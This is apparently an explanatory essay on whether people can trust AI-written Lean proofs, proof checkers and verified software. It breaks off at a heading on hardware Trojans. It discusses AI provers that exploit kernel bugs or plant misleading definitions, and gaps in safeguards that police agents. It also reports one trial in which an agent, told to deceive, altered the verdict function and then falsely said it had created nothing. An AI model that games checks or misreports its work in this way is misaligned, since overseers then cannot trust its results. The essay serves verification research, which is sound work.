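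In 2017 Pedro Fonseca and colleagues found 16 bugs in three verified distributed systems, which are programs that keep several computers working together. Some of the bugs crashed servers or gave users wrong results. None was in the protocols that the proofs covered. Most were at the boundary between proved and unproved code, for example where a program sends messages over a network or saves data to disk.

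A test in April 2026 gave a similar result for software that AI had written. Ten AI agents had built lean-zip, a Lean program for compressing files, and proved that decompressing a compressed file of less than a gigabyte gives back the original. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes how a programmer had Claude attack lean-zip by fuzzing, which means running it on huge numbers of odd or damaged inputs. The programmer first removed the theorems and documentation so that Claude would not learn that the code was verified and give up early.

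Claude ran 16 fuzzing programs for about 19 hours and tried more than 105 million inputs. It found no memory errors in lean-zip's own code but found one in Lean's runtime. To store n bytes, the runtime reserved n + 24 bytes of memory. When n was 2⁶⁴ − 1, the largest number that fits in 64 bits, the sum overflowed to 23. The runtime then reserved a tiny block and let the program read a practically unlimited amount of data into it. A damaged 156-byte ZIP file could trigger the error, which was present in every version of Lean 4 up to then.

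Claude also found that lean-zip crashed when a file's header gave an impossibly large size. The error was in the ZIP archive reader, which the AI agents had not verified. The main theorem was true, but it covered only files that lean-zip had compressed itself, not other files that an attacker could send.

The error in Lean's runtime matters more for proof checking, because a Lean proof about a program assumes that the runtime works correctly. Data that overflows its block of memory can overwrite whatever is stored next to it, which in a checker might include the record of which theorems have passed. The test did not show that anyone could use this error to get a false proof accepted.

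All these bugs were honest mistakes, and much of the confidence in verified software depends on its developers being honest too. Monniaux and Boulmé note that people have found about one critical bug a year in Coq, the proof assistant that checks CompCert. They consider this a small risk because CompCert's designers are unlikely to exploit such a bug on purpose. However, an AI that supplied both a compiler and its proof might exploit one.

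An AI could supply a valid proof and still cause harm. Some of CompCert's instructions stand for several real ones, and unproved code expands them later. Monniaux and Boulmé describe cases where that code overwrote a register that the formal description implied it would leave unchanged. On some processors, one such register held the address a function returns to. This did no damage, because CompCert always saved that address elsewhere first. But a common optimisation skips the saving step in simple functions. Somebody could have added that optimisation with a correct proof, and the compiler would then have generated programs that jump to the wrong place.

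## con-leche, a proof checker written and proved by an AI

Con-leche is a checker for Lean proofs. Anthropic's model Claude wrote both the program and the proof that it never accepts a contradiction, whereas people wrote Candle and proved it correct. Joachim Breitner supervised the work at the Lean FRO, the organisation that develops Lean. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) traces the project to the summer of 2026, when AI models were finding errors in Lean's checkers. Adding more checkers helped, but Breitner thought the real fix was a checker that had itself been proved correct.

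Lean has come with con-leche since October 2026. In November, Alpöge published an AI-written Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers, and Lean users ran con-leche to check the proof. Their confidence in the result therefore depended partly on a checker that an AI had also written.

### What Claude proved

According to de Moura, the theorem is that every environment con-leche accepts has a model in set theory. An environment is all the definitions, axioms and theorems a file has added so far. In Mario Carneiro's model of Lean, as in the one behind Candle, types stand for sets and values stand for members of those sets. Lean treats a proposition as a type and its proofs as values of that type, so a true proposition stands for a set with one member and a false one stands for the empty set.

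Suppose that con-leche accepted a proof of False:

1. By the theorem, the accepted environment has a model.
2. In that model, the proof stands for a member of the set for False.
3. That set is empty, so there is no such member.

So con-leche can't accept a proof of False, however cleverly somebody constructs the file. Testing could never establish this for every possible file. Read literally, the theorem also means con-leche has to refuse a file that adds False as an axiom. The official kernel would accept that file and leave people to notice the axiom.

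Because of Gödel's limit, the proof has to assume something stronger than Lean's own logic, namely that a set theory with some very large sets is consistent. *Reflections on Trusting Lean* (2026) attributes the general belief that Lean's logic is consistent to models built in this kind of set theory, so anyone who already trusts that logic takes on little extra risk.

The proof did not make con-leche slow. On Mathlib, Lean's 2.5-million-line mathematics library, it executed 31% fewer instructions than the official kernel and finished in about 100 seconds on eight threads. By late November, it was executing about half as many instructions as the official kernel in the Lean Kernel Arena. con-leche gave no wrong answers in the Arena's tests. It rejected 94 of 97 invalid files, accepted 144 of 150 valid ones, and gave no verdict on the other nine. Some checkers without a proof are much faster,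 and the fastest takes about one minute of processor time on Mathlib, compared with 17 for con-leche.

### con-ron and lean4lean

Claude's proof is about con-leche's source code, which Lean's compiler and runtime turn into a working program. To guard against errors there, Breitner had an AI translate con-leche into Rust and used a tool called Aeneas to prove that the translation follows con-leche's checking algorithm. The Rust version is called con-ron. (The names are Spanish for "with milk" and "with rum".)

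De Moura recommends running con-leche and con-ron together. Any remaining soundness bug in con-leche is most likely in Lean's compiler or runtime, including its code for very large whole numbers. Rust's compiler and runtime are unlikely to have the same bug, so con-ron would probably reject a false proof that con-leche accepted because of it. But running con-ron too doesn't protect against a mistake in the algorithm, because both checkers use the same one. In the Arena, the two decline the same number of files.

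The proof for Carneiro's lean4lean is meant to show that the checker follows a formal description of Lean's type theory. But con-leche's theorem would allow the program to depart from Lean's official rules as long as everything it accepted still had a model. In August, lean4lean's proof did not yet cover inductive types, where the Collatz bug was. In October, de Moura expected the whole proof to be finished within a few months.

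Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "lean4lean"* describes lean4lean as "not really an independent implementation", because Carneiro derived it directly from the official kernel's code. That makes it less useful as a second check on that kernel, but it makes the proof more valuable, because completing the proof would test the design that most Lean users already depend on.

### Relying on the old kernel for one proof

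con-leche's correctness proof is itself a Lean proof, and the official kernel, which has no such proof, checked it. The argument looks circular, but it does reduce what people have to trust. Without con-leche, the official kernel has to be right about every proof that anybody submits. With con-leche, it has to be right about one proof, which people can recheck as often as they like.

That one proof is an attractive target, though, because if it is faulty, con-leche might accept false proofs while people believe that it can't. The theorem could be weaker than it looks, its proof could exploit a bug in the official kernel, or the running program could differ from the source code.

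### A theorem weaker than it looks

If Claude's definition of a model allowed the set for False to have a member, step 3 above would fail and the theorem would be worthless. The theorem also covers only the files con-leche accepts, so a program that rejected every file would satisfy it. Testing on the Arena's valid files rules out that extreme case.

Consistency is also weaker than truth. *Reflections on Trusting Lean* describes a model of ordinary set theory in which "set theory is inconsistent" holds. The model contains no contradiction, but it has extra "whole numbers" beyond 0, 1, 2 and so on, and one of them encodes the supposed proof of inconsistency. A checker could therefore be consistent and still accept a false statement about ordinary numbers. To rule this out, a reader has to confirm that con-leche's model interprets Lean's numbers as the ordinary ones.

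Only someone who knows both Lean and set theory can do this, by reading the theorem and the definitions behind it. *Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP\* = RE* (2026) describes such an audit for a quantum computing result for which language models had written all the Lean code. An author of the original mathematical paper joined the project's team to trace the main theorem's definitions down to Lean's basic notions and check for weakened conclusions and extra assumptions.

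Breitner supervised the work on con-leche closely, and the project has published an outline of the proof. Nobody outside the project seems to have published a similar audit. One audit would also not be enough, because Lean's developers are revising the kernel's rules and Breitner is changing con-leche and its proof to match. Readers would have to recheck any definition that changed. Arthur Adjedj, who is making many of these revisions, is also working on simpler kernels whose specifications would be easier for people to check.

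### A proof that exploits the official kernel

If Claude had found an unknown soundness bug in the official kernel, it could have used the bug to prove any theorem, including this one. *Safety Is $\Pi_1$, Provability Is $\Sigma_1$* (2026) lists the ways to deal with doubts about a kernel: recheck the proof with an independent checker, prove the kernel correct in another theory, or keep the kernel small enough for people to check.

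Anyone with a computer can recheck the proof, and the Arena appears to have done so. Its tests include a 669 MB file named con-leche, apparently the checker's own code and proof. Of the Arena's 36 checkers, 27 accept the file, including nanoda and lean4lean, and seven decline it or fail to finish. The other two reject it, but they also wrongly reject many other valid files.

The 27 passes are fairly good evidence, because an exploit would have had to get past every checker. However, some of the checkers share code, and in July the false Collatz disproof passed both the official kernel and a week-old copy of nanoda. con-leche is one of the 27, but its own result counts for little, because a flawed checker might accept a proof that relies on its flaw. Each time a kernel bug is fixed and the proof still passes, the evidence gets a little stronger, because a proof that depended on that bug would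 now fail.

Checking the theorem in another proof assistant would be stronger evidence, because a bug in Lean's kernel could not make that assistant accept a false proof. *Reflections on Trusting Lean* proposes verifying a Lean kernel outside Lean by formalising Carneiro's model in Isabelle/ZF, a version of Isabelle based on set theory. It describes this as a substantial task that remains to be done.

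Breitner had not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit a Lean bug without being asked to. This is mildly reassuring, but a successful exploit might leave no visible evidence.

### A fault below the source code

Lean's kernel checks proofs about a program's definitions, but the computer runs compiled code, which can behave differently. The bogus proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that Trail of Bits published in September depended on such a mismatch in a low-level function for extracting part of a string. The error affected every stable version of Lean up to 4.33.1, but the kernel was working correctly. A similar error in a function that con-leche uses could make the checker accept a false proof even though Claude's theorem is true.

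The obvious check is to run con-ron as well, which any Lean user can do with `lake check --paranoid`, the command that rechecks a proof with all of Lean's kernels. The command also runs a copy of the official kernel that stops if it detects corrupted memory, whereas an ordinary build might silently give a wrong answer.

con-ron also gives some protection against a backdoor like Thompson's. Lean's compiler is largely a Lean program, so it could carry one, but con-ron does not go through that compiler. However, the two checkers normally have LLVM in common. Lean translates programs into C and uses Clang to compile the result, and Clang and the Rust compiler both use LLVM to generate machine instructions. An accidental error in LLVM is unlikely to damage both checkers in the same way, but a planted one might. Compiling Lean's C code with GCC would remove this overlap.

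Candle's proof goes further, down to the machine instructions. De Moura says Lean's developers want to verify parts of their compiler. The Arena also lists con-agua, an x86-64 assembly program whose name and scores suggest it is another version of con-leche. An assembly program needs no compiler, so a proof about it would leave less to trust.

### Checkers whose code no person reviewed

Philipp (*Zero-Trust Formal Methods*, 2026) gave AI agents more freedom. A person decided what to build and reviewed the specifications, but nobody reviewed the code or the proofs. The agents, most of them copies of Claude Opus 5.5, built checkers for the answers of automated solvers. For example, security engineers use these solvers to find out whether any attack on a system exists. People can examine an attack that a solver finds, but they need other evidence when it reports that none exists.

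The evidence is a certificate, a list of steps that a checker can follow without searching. In this small example, the solver reports that no values of x and y satisfy the first four lines:

```
1. x or y
2. x or not y
3. not x or y
4. not x or not y
5. x               (from lines 1 and 2)
6. contradiction   (from lines 5, 3 and 4)
```

If x were false, line 1 would make y true and line 2 would make y false, so x must be true. But then line 3 makes y true and line 4 makes y false. The solver had to find these steps, while the checker only has to confirm them.

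For each kind of certificate, agents first wrote a specification in Isabelle, a proof that the checking rules were sound, and a slow reference checker. For most kinds, other agents then wrote a faster checker in Rust and proved it correct with Verus, a tool for verifying Rust programs. After review, Philipp froze the specifications so that the agents writing the checkers couldn't weaken them. A separate agent reran every test from a clean copy before accepting any work.

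The agents wrote 44,653 lines of Isabelle and 87,245 lines of Rust for the fast checkers. Verus relies on the solver z3, so Philipp ran the finished checkers on all 3,726 answers that z3 had given while Verus verified 20 Rust packages, including the checkers themselves. The checkers certified every answer. The fast checker for certificates like the one above was about eight times faster than cake_lpr, an earlier checker whose proof extends to machine code through CakeML. The new checker's proof does not extend to machine code, so it relies on the ordinary Rust compiler.

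Philipp lists what people still have to trust:

- the Isabelle kernel and the software that turns Isabelle definitions into programs
- the Rust compiler and the compilers for the reference checkers
- the part of Verus that translates Rust programs
- the programs that read input files and print verdicts
- the specifications, including the versions of them written for Verus
- the tools that stop agents from changing protected files

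The list leaves out the hardware, the operating system and the build machine, because Philipp did not consider attacks on them.

### Faults that passed the agents' own tests

The agents' own tests missed several serious faults. Philipp found them through independent review, differential testing (running two programs on the same input and comparing the results) and mutation testing (making deliberate changes to see whether the checks detect them).

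| Fault | How it came to light |
|---|---|
| Two programs read a specially constructed name differently, so a false result counted as certified | The fourth of six independent reviews |
| The proof did not cover the final message, so an altered checker could print "verified" for every proof it rejected | Mutation testing |
| The tests for one input reader missed 15 of 18 deliberate errors, three of which could have led to false results | Independent review and mutation testing |
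| The two checkers for certificates like the example read some input files differently | Differential testing |

Four of the six reviews in the first row found problems, though the agents' tool had reported complete success each time. The reviewers were also AI agents. They worked separately, but all the agents came from one family of models, so they may all have missed the same problems.

Human programmers make similar mistakes. Philipp's tests also showed that drat-trim, a widely used certificate checker, treats a number with a leading zero as octal, or base 8. It therefore read -010 as -8 instead of -10, and accepted a proof of a contradiction where there was none.

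Philipp also planted faults to test the safeguards. The verified checker rejected all five false certificates, but the tools for policing the agents had six gaps. For example, the file protection blocked ordinary editing tools but not some typed commands. In an earlier trial, Philipp had told agents to get past the checks by deception. One of them altered the function that prints the verdict, then reported that it had created nothing. Philipp closed the gaps, but warns that the fixes may not stop new variants of the attacks.

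All these checks would miss some possible backdoors. The specification requires only that the checker never accept a false certificate, so a checker could meet it and still reject valid certificates whenever a hidden trigger appeared, or secretly copy its input somewhere else. con-leche's theorem does not rule out these backdoors either.

Philipp writes that the data "do not tell honest error apart from gaming". A test that misses an error looks the same whether the agent was careless or wanted an easy pass. The safeguards can catch a fault whatever its cause. The cause matters more for the faults they miss, because honest mistakes occur wherever a task is difficult, while an agent trying to cheat would put faults where it expected nobody to look.

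### Keel, a checker inside Linux

AI also helped to write the proofs for Keel, a checker that runs inside the core of Linux. Linux lets users load small programs there if they pass a safety test, but the test rejects some safe programs. One such program writes two pieces of data into an 800-byte space. If the first piece is n bytes long, the second can be at most 800 − n, so they always fit. Linux rejects the program because it tracks the second piece's starting point and length separately, as if the piece could reach byte 1,600.

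An existing research system lets the user supply a proof that the program is safe. The proof for this example has 33 steps and takes up 852 bytes. In *Keel*, Cai, Chang and Nagarakatte (2026) found 13 bugs in that system's checker, which is about 5,000 lines of C. For some kinds of step, the checker accepted the user's conclusion without verifying it. They showed that a forged proof could make Linux accept an unsafe program, which could compromise the whole machine.

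Keel replaces that checker. A Lean proof shows that Keel accepts a proof only when the safety condition holds, and that its C code follows the verified algorithm without memory errors. The Lean proof also establishes a limit on how much time and memory Keel can use, so a hostile user can't stall the machine with an enormous proof. Keel is about 1.3 times as fast as the old checker and rejects the forged proofs. People still have to trust the C compiler, the program that prints Keel's C code, and the part of Linux that works out which safety condition to prove. Keel's proof also depends on Lean's kernel, as con-leche's does.

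## How much of a checker people can build and audit without AI

People who don't want to depend on an AI-written checker such as con-leche can still write their own. The smallest useful checkers fit on a few printed pages, and some have a single author. Finding a fault that somebody has hidden in a program of that size is much harder than writing the program. People can no longer realistically read the proofs themselves, because AI systems now produce millions of lines of them.

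### Checkers that one person wrote

Norman Megill designed the proof language Metamath in the early 1990s, and Raph Levien later wrote a checker for it in about 350 lines of Python. The program can be this short because it has only one main operation, substitution. Suppose a proof file contains this rule, in which P and Q can stand for any formula:

```
from P and (P implies Q), conclude Q
```

A proof uses the rule by naming the formulas to put in place of P and Q. Here P is "x = 2" and Q is "x + x = 4":

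1. x = 2 (already established)
2. x = 2 implies x + x = 4 (already established)
3. x + x = 4 (from the rule)

The checker makes both replacements, compares the results with lines 1 and 2 symbol by symbol, and accepts line 3 if they match. It also restricts which variables may occur together, because a careless substitution can change what a formula means. The rules of logic are in the proof file with the axioms of set theory, not in the program, so a reader has to inspect them there.

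Larger checkers have more of the logic built in. The last column assumes that a person reads 200 lines an hour.

| Checker | Main author | Approximate size | Time to read once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metamath checker in Python | Raph Levien | 350 lines | Under 2 hours |
| HOL Light kernel | John Harrison | 400 lines | 2 hours |
| Lean's official kernel | Leonardo de Moura | Several thousand lines | A few working days |
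| Coq's logical core, as Adams counted it | Many people | 13,000 lines | 65 hours |

One person can also write a second checker for Lean, as Chris Bailey did with nanoda. So people can build a checker without AI, but it may still contain mistakes, as shown by the errors AI found in Lean's kernel and nanoda.

A verifier could avoid the larger kernels by asking the stronger prover for a Metamath proof instead of a Lean one. The proof would be much longer, because it would have to write out each step of calculations that Lean's kernel does automatically. The prover would do this extra work, which seems appropriate since it is the more capable party. People would have to restate the theorem in Metamath and check that the new statement means the same as the old one.

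The length of a checker's source can also be a misleading measure of how much a person has to trust. Levien's 350-line checker runs on a Python interpreter, a far larger program written in C. The C checker from *A Trustworthy Proof Checker* has 803 lines, but a person can compare its machine instructions with its source, so it probably leaves less to trust.

### Looking for a planted fault

People worried early about hidden faults in voting machines, because whoever writes the software may want to change the result. Ka-Ping Yee designed Pvote, a voting program of about 460 lines of Python, to be as secure and easy to verify as possible. Yee and the computer scientist David Wagner then planted a bug in the program and had reviewers search for it. Financial Cryptography's *The Ka-Ping challenge* (2013) includes Wagner's description of the exercise.

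The reviewers had a lot of help. They knew that a marked region of 100 lines contained at least one bug. They had a document arguing in detail why the original program was secure, and they could question the authors during the review. Yee and Wagner picked a bug that would not show up in the usual pre-election test, in which officials cast a few ballots and check the count, so the reviewers had to find it by reading.

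Someone reviewing a checker from a stronger prover would have few of these advantages. Nobody would tell them whether it had a fault, and they would have to search the whole kernel instead of 100 lines. At 200 lines an hour, a person can read Pvote's marked region in half an hour, but working out how each line could go wrong in combination with the rest of the program takes longer.

Yee and Wagner also told the reviewers to treat them as adversaries who might lie. To save time, they promised to answer truthfully any question the reviewers could settle mechanically or from an independent source, such as how a Python command behaves. It would be sensible for people who question an AI about its own code to use its answers when they can confirm them another way, and to ignore its opinion on whether the code is safe.

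At Rice University, students planted flaws in a demonstration voting machine of about 2,000 lines of Java, and other students audited the results. Bannet, Price and colleagues (2004), in *Hack-a-Vote*, concluded that bugs were easy to put into such a system and difficult to detect in an audit. Professionals have also had trouble. In 1987 the US National Security Agency invited James Gosler, a specialist in hidden software flaws, to teach its analysts. Gosler had concealed malicious code in a program of only 3,000 lines, and none of the NSA team found it. The story lacks technical details, including how long they looked, so it is weaker evidence than a controlled experiment.

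### Code that looks innocent

In the Underhanded C Contest, which Scott Craver started in 2005, programmers wrote short, readable C programs that secretly did something malicious. The 2015 task was a routine for inspecting nuclear warheads, which compares the radiation from an object with a reference measurement and reports whether they match. Contestants had to make it accept a fake.

Linus Åkesson won by splitting the routine between two files. One file stored each measurement as an 8-byte number. The other read the same memory as 4-byte numbers, because the type name `float_t` had a different meaning in each file. The routine therefore compared garbled data. A reader who examined either file alone would have seen nothing wrong.

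Many of these tricks depend on C, which lets one part of a program misread data that another part stored. A verifier can rule them out by insisting on a stricter language such as OCaml, which would reject Åkesson's mismatch. But Adams's altered sample of HOL Light code was only 24 lines of OCaml, so a strict language doesn't remove the danger.

In 2024 an attacker used unreadable data to hide a backdoor in xz, a free file-compression program that many versions of Linux include. Somebody using the name Jia Tan had spent more than two years sending useful improvements, while other accounts, probably run by the same people, pressed the tired maintainer to accept help. Jia Tan became a co-maintainer and released two versions containing the backdoor.

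The malicious code was in compressed files that looked like damaged samples for testing xz. An extra instruction in a build script unpacked it and added it to the finished library. That instruction was only in the release packages that Jia Tan prepared, not in the public source repository, so people who read the repository could not have found it, even though Linux distributions were building from published source. On some systems, the remote login program loads the library, and the backdoor let anyone with a particular secret key run commands there.

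Jia Tan also made one harmful change in a build file that anyone could read. The file contained a small test program that checked whether Linux could restrict what xz was allowed to do. Jia Tan added a stray full stop to the program, so it never compiled and the build left the restriction out.

Andres Freund, a software engineer at Microsoft, discovered the xz Utils backdoor in March 2024 after noticing that logins were taking about half a second longer than usual. No audit of the source had found it. An unintended side effect had also exposed the backdoor in Thompson's trial at Bell Labs.

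Proof checkers could suffer the same attack, because they also come with build scripts and deliberately malformed test files. Nobody reads a test file of several hundred megabytes. People can defend a small checker simply by compiling it from a few readable files and giving the build access to nothing else. This is feasible for 400 lines of source, but it would be far more difficult for the whole of Lean.

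### Auditing a proof from an untrusted author

Even with a sound checker, people have to make sure that it checked the right thing. Adams calls this work proof auditing and argues that an expert should do it independently, with suitable scepticism and without regard to the reputation of whoever wrote the proof. An auditor has to settle five matters:

- whether the supplied files actually produce the theorem when somebody runs them
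- whether the formal statement, and every definition beneath it, has the intended meaning
- whether any added axioms contradict the logic or each other
- whether the checker applied only valid rules
- whether the screen shows the theorem that the checker proved

Adams's example is the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, which Thomas Hales organised because referees could not fully verify the original proof by reading it. The original had about 300 pages of text and 40,000 lines of code. After five years, the referees had found no error but would say only that they were "99% certain" it was correct.

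The formal version solved that problem but created work for an auditor. Hales divided the main text into about 700 lemmas, offered a cash reward for each, and accepted proofs from around ten contributors. A contribution could contain any code, as long as it added no axioms and stored the agreed result under the agreed name. This was a reasonable way to pay for honest work, but a hostile contributor could have submitted code that ran Adams's renaming trick in the same session as everyone else's proofs.

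The last theorem in the main session has this form:

```
(the list of graphs is complete) and (the inequalities hold)
    implies the Kepler conjecture
```

A program generated with Isabelle produced the list of graphs, and about 600 separate HOL Light sessions proved the inequalities. A special routine confirmed that these sessions had not used conflicting definitions. No single run of one kernel covers the whole result, so an auditor has to check both the pieces and how they fit together.

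Adams proposed moving the proof into HOL Zero, Adams's own deliberately simple proof assistant, and auditing it there. In *Flyspecking Flyspeck*, Chow (2025) asked whether Lean users could likewise export a proof and validate it with separate software. Chow also noticed that the second program might use the same version of GMP, a popular library for calculating with very large numbers, so an error in GMP could affect both checks.

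### Reading what the theorem says

On the Xena blog, Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, lists tests for AI-written Lean. The first is to compare the Lean statement with the claim in the accompanying paper. Buzzard gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is false. It states that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for natural numbers a, b and c when n is at least 3, but Lean counts 0 as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

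This test can fail without any trickery. OpenAI's October release included Lean code for 290 results, but for about 38 of them the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem, and OpenAI never claimed that it did. For example, one paper announces a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but the theorem in its Lean file is a corollary from partway through the paper.

A theorem's formal statement can also be long. Just stating the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, in Lean takes more than 10,000 lines beyond Lean's standard mathematics library. The company Axiom announced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of a large part of algebra. The file that states the theorem imports more than 250,000 lines from an AI-written library, about 5,600 of which contain the definitions that matter. A person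 could read 5,600 lines in 28 hours, but Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the definitions of the sporadic groups, the exceptional cases in the list.

Buzzard considers Axiom's proof by far the best evidence that the statement is right. This makes sense for honest mistakes, because a wrong definition usually makes a deep theorem false and so unprovable. The evidence is much weaker if the prover chose the definitions. Suppose it defined powers so that aⁿ is always 1. Fermat's Last Theorem would then mean that 1 + 1 is not 1, which is true and takes one line to prove. A more capable prover would hide the change better. The verifier needs to get its definitions from a source the prover could not influence, or have people read them.

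### Millions of lines

AI systems write proofs much faster than people can read them. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof Code is a system of AI agents for proving facts about software, and its first large target was Signal, a private messaging app. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) describes about 6.5 million lines of Lean proof that depend on about 26,000 trusted lines. The trusted lines state the security properties and define what each instruction of a 64-bit ARM processor does. One agent wrote specifications with human guidance, others looked for proofs on their own, and the system kept only proofs that Lean's kernel accepted against the approved specification.

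The table again assumes 200 lines an hour, with 2,000 working hours in a year.

| Material | Lines | Time for one reader |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted part of the Signal work | 26,000 | 130 hours, or just over three weeks |
| Proofs in the Signal work | 6.5 million | Over 16 years |
| Claude's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem | 13 million | Over 32 years |
| Anthropic's proofs about software libraries | 180 million | 450 years |

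The announcement *Formal Verification of Signal's Protocol with Gemini* (Kohli and Chaudhuri, 2026) reports that the Signal proofs are over three million lines long. Reviewing them would take one person more than seven years.

The Fermat proof includes 29,500 intermediate theorems, according to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026). About 740 people would have had to read eight hours a day to keep up with Claude for the 11 days it spent writing. The Signal figures suggest a better solution than hiring more readers, because people have to read only the trusted lines, and there are about 250 lines of proof for each of those.

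The estimate of 130 hours is optimistic, because an AI helped to write those lines and readers who distrust it will go more slowly. At 20 lines an hour, one person would need 1,300 hours, or about eight months. That is expensive but possible, and an organisation could pay several people to do it separately. Finding a mistake would be worth the expense. If the 26,000 lines describe one processor instruction wrongly, for example, the proofs in all 6.5 million lines may be correct but not apply to the real processor.

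People can test a specification as well as read it. The DeepMind team put two old bugs back into test copies of the program, and the agents proved that each one broke a security theorem. EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026) adds that the work took four weeks and that the agents flagged about 1 per cent of the codebase for closer human review. The test shows that the theorems are substantive, but not that they would catch an unknown bug. An AI trying to weaken a specification would make sure that it still caught the famous bugs. The agents also chose which 1 per cent of the code people should review more closely.

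According to the same article, the proofs cover a small command-line program built with Signal's code, for conversations between two people, and leave out key generation. A reader who saw only the headline could easily think they covered the whole app.

Anthropic, working with a company called Theorem, had Claude prove that programs built from 123 open-source libraries would not crash. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) argues that such proofs used to take experts years, too long for most real projects. The proofs total 180 million lines, according to Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs to Verify 123 Open Source* (2026). A Russian news report, OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), puts the proof for a typical program of 18,000 processor instructions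 at about 600,000 lines of Rocq, or 33 lines per instruction.

The specifications came from fuzzing tests, small programs that feed random inputs to a library and check for crashes. Claude's tools turned each test into a formal claim about every input below 64 megabytes, and Claude then proved the claim. In the process, Claude found and prepared fixes for hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed. One of them, in the XML-reading library libexpat, let data overflow its block of memory.

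Starting from existing tests is a good way to limit an AI's influence over a specification, because the tests had a purpose and a history before the AI was involved. However, the resulting claims are modest. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that they cover 239 particular ways into the libraries, on a model of one type of processor running Linux, and rule out crashes, memory errors and failed internal checks. A program can avoid all of these and still give wrong answers, as Thompson's altered login program did when it accepted a secret password without crashing.

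DeMillo and Lipton object to replacing readers with checkers. In 1979, with Alan Perlis, they argued that mathematicians come to believe a theorem through a social process in which people read the proof, criticise it, simplify it and use it elsewhere. They think the volume of AI-written proofs is certain to overwhelm the limited supply of human attention. This is a serious complaint in mathematics, where people want to understand why something is true. It has less force for a proof about Signal's machine code, which nobody would have read for insight anyway. But statements and definitions also need human attention, so the shortage affects software too. If each of a thousand projects has 26,000 trusted lines, reading them all once takes 65 years.

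### Proofs too large to check twice

Buzzard's next test is whether the code compiles, which is hard to check for the largest proofs. Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at the 13 million lines of code on Fermat's Last Theorem. Buzzard tried to compile them in a sandbox and quickly ran out of memory. Anthropic then provided temporary access to a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory, and the proof compiled there.

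Lending the machine was helpful between people who trust each other. But a verifier facing a stronger prover could not accept such an offer, because whoever controls the machine controls the checker, compiler, operating system and chip. The verifier would need large computers of its own, or proofs small enough to check on the ones it has.

Lean's `lake check` command runs a second checker by writing the whole development to a file, which the external checker then checks in full. De Moura says this approach doesn't scale to the largest developments. A repository for one theorem in information theory, the general Courtade–Kumar theorem, already has more than 50 million lines of Lean, and Lean users are proposing libraries of over a billion lines.

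Speed alone may not be the main obstacle. At the speed con-leche reached on Mathlib, checking a billion lines would take about 11 hours, though this is only a rough estimate because real proofs vary so much. The changes de Moura wants suggest other obstacles. They include a compact binary format for exported proofs, to replace the current text format, and incremental checking, in which an external checker keeps its earlier results and rechecks only what has changed.

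A new binary format and incremental checking would both bring back some risk. The format would need to be as strict as the text format that stopped January's false proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Incremental checking requires a stored record of what has already passed, and anyone who could alter that record could mark a false proof as passed without getting it through the checker. Until these tools exist, people may have to rely on the official kernel alone for the largest proofs, which are also the ones they are least likely to be able to read.

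### A bet on 48 hours

In September 2026 two programmers, who sign themselves Max and Thomas, bet $256 on whether people would notice a false AI-written proof in time. Max wins if all of the following happen within a year:

- Somebody publishes an AI-generated Lean proof of a significant result.
- The proof passes Comparator.
- At least two experienced Lean programmers spend time examining and discussing it.
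- It takes at least 48 hours for anyone to discover that the proof is flawed, either because its statement is subtly wrong or because it exploits a weakness in Lean.

The loser will give the money to a charity of the winner's choice. Both men expect more soundness bugs and expect AI systems to exploit them. They disagree about whether experts would be fooled for two days.

Max has worked with formal methods for about eight years. He expects AI companies to train their models heavily on Lean proofs, since a computer can check them, and he thinks such training reliably produces models that cheat. He suggests that models may already have cheated in Lean, because it is unclear whether OpenAI found all of its kernel bugs by looking for them or came across some when a model cheated. He also points to computer security, where clever attacks such as RowHammer keep breaking assumptions that seemed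 safe.

Thomas, who writes and reviews metaprograms for Mathlib, thinks a hack usually works against only one way of inspecting a proof, and Lean offers many. For instance, a program could print every declaration as ordinary source code and read it back in, a test that the bad declaration in the false Collatz disproof fails. The commands that let a file interfere with Lean's normal behaviour are also distinctive, so a plain text search will find most of them. If the trick lies in the kernel, the exported proof still has to contain it, and people can study that file without running any of the prover's code.

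These are good reasons to expect that experts would find a strange declaration once they suspected one. The number of lines has little effect on a text search. Thomas is less confident that they would find a small exploit inside an enormous proof, and he admits he has said little about false or misleading definitions. A bad definition needs no suspicious commands and passes every kernel, so it may be Max's best chance of winning. A reader would have to understand the mathematics to notice it, and two days is not long to read 5,600 lines of definitions that carefully.

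The bet can count only flaws that somebody finds, so Thomas would win if an AI published a false proof and nobody noticed the error before the year ended.

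## Hidden circuits in the chip that runs the checker

A person can read a 400-line kernel and compare a small checker's machine instructions with its source, but the processor still determines what those instructions do. Candle's proof ends at a mathematical model of the processor, which formalizes the manual's description of each instruction. If the chip also contains an undocumented circuit, the proof is still correct for the model, but the model doesn't fully describe the chip.

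Checkers constantly use the instruction for comparing two numbers. An altered chip could carry it out like this:

```
Manual:        answer "equal" if a and b are the same
Altered chip:  answer "equal" if a and b are the same,
               or if a hidden trigger has fired
```

A checker running on this chip could accept a line that doesn't follow from the lines before it. Testing is unlikely to expose the change, because there are 2¹²⁸ pairs of 64-bit numbers and trying them all at a billion a second would take about 10²² years. Even testing every pair would miss a trigger that depends on what the chip did earlier.

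Yang, Hicks and colleagues point out in *A2* (2016) that software cannot detect many kinds of hardware flaw, and that a hardware attack can undermine correct software in every layer above it. Milos Prvulovic, a computer scientist at Georgia Tech, told *Communications of the ACM* that even most security researchers had assumed that hardware works as specified.

Most companies that design chips don't own a factory. They send another company a layout file, which gives the shape of every layer, and get finished chips back. Someone at the factory, or someone who intercepts the file, could add a hardware Trojan, a malicious change to the circuit.

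### Changing the doping

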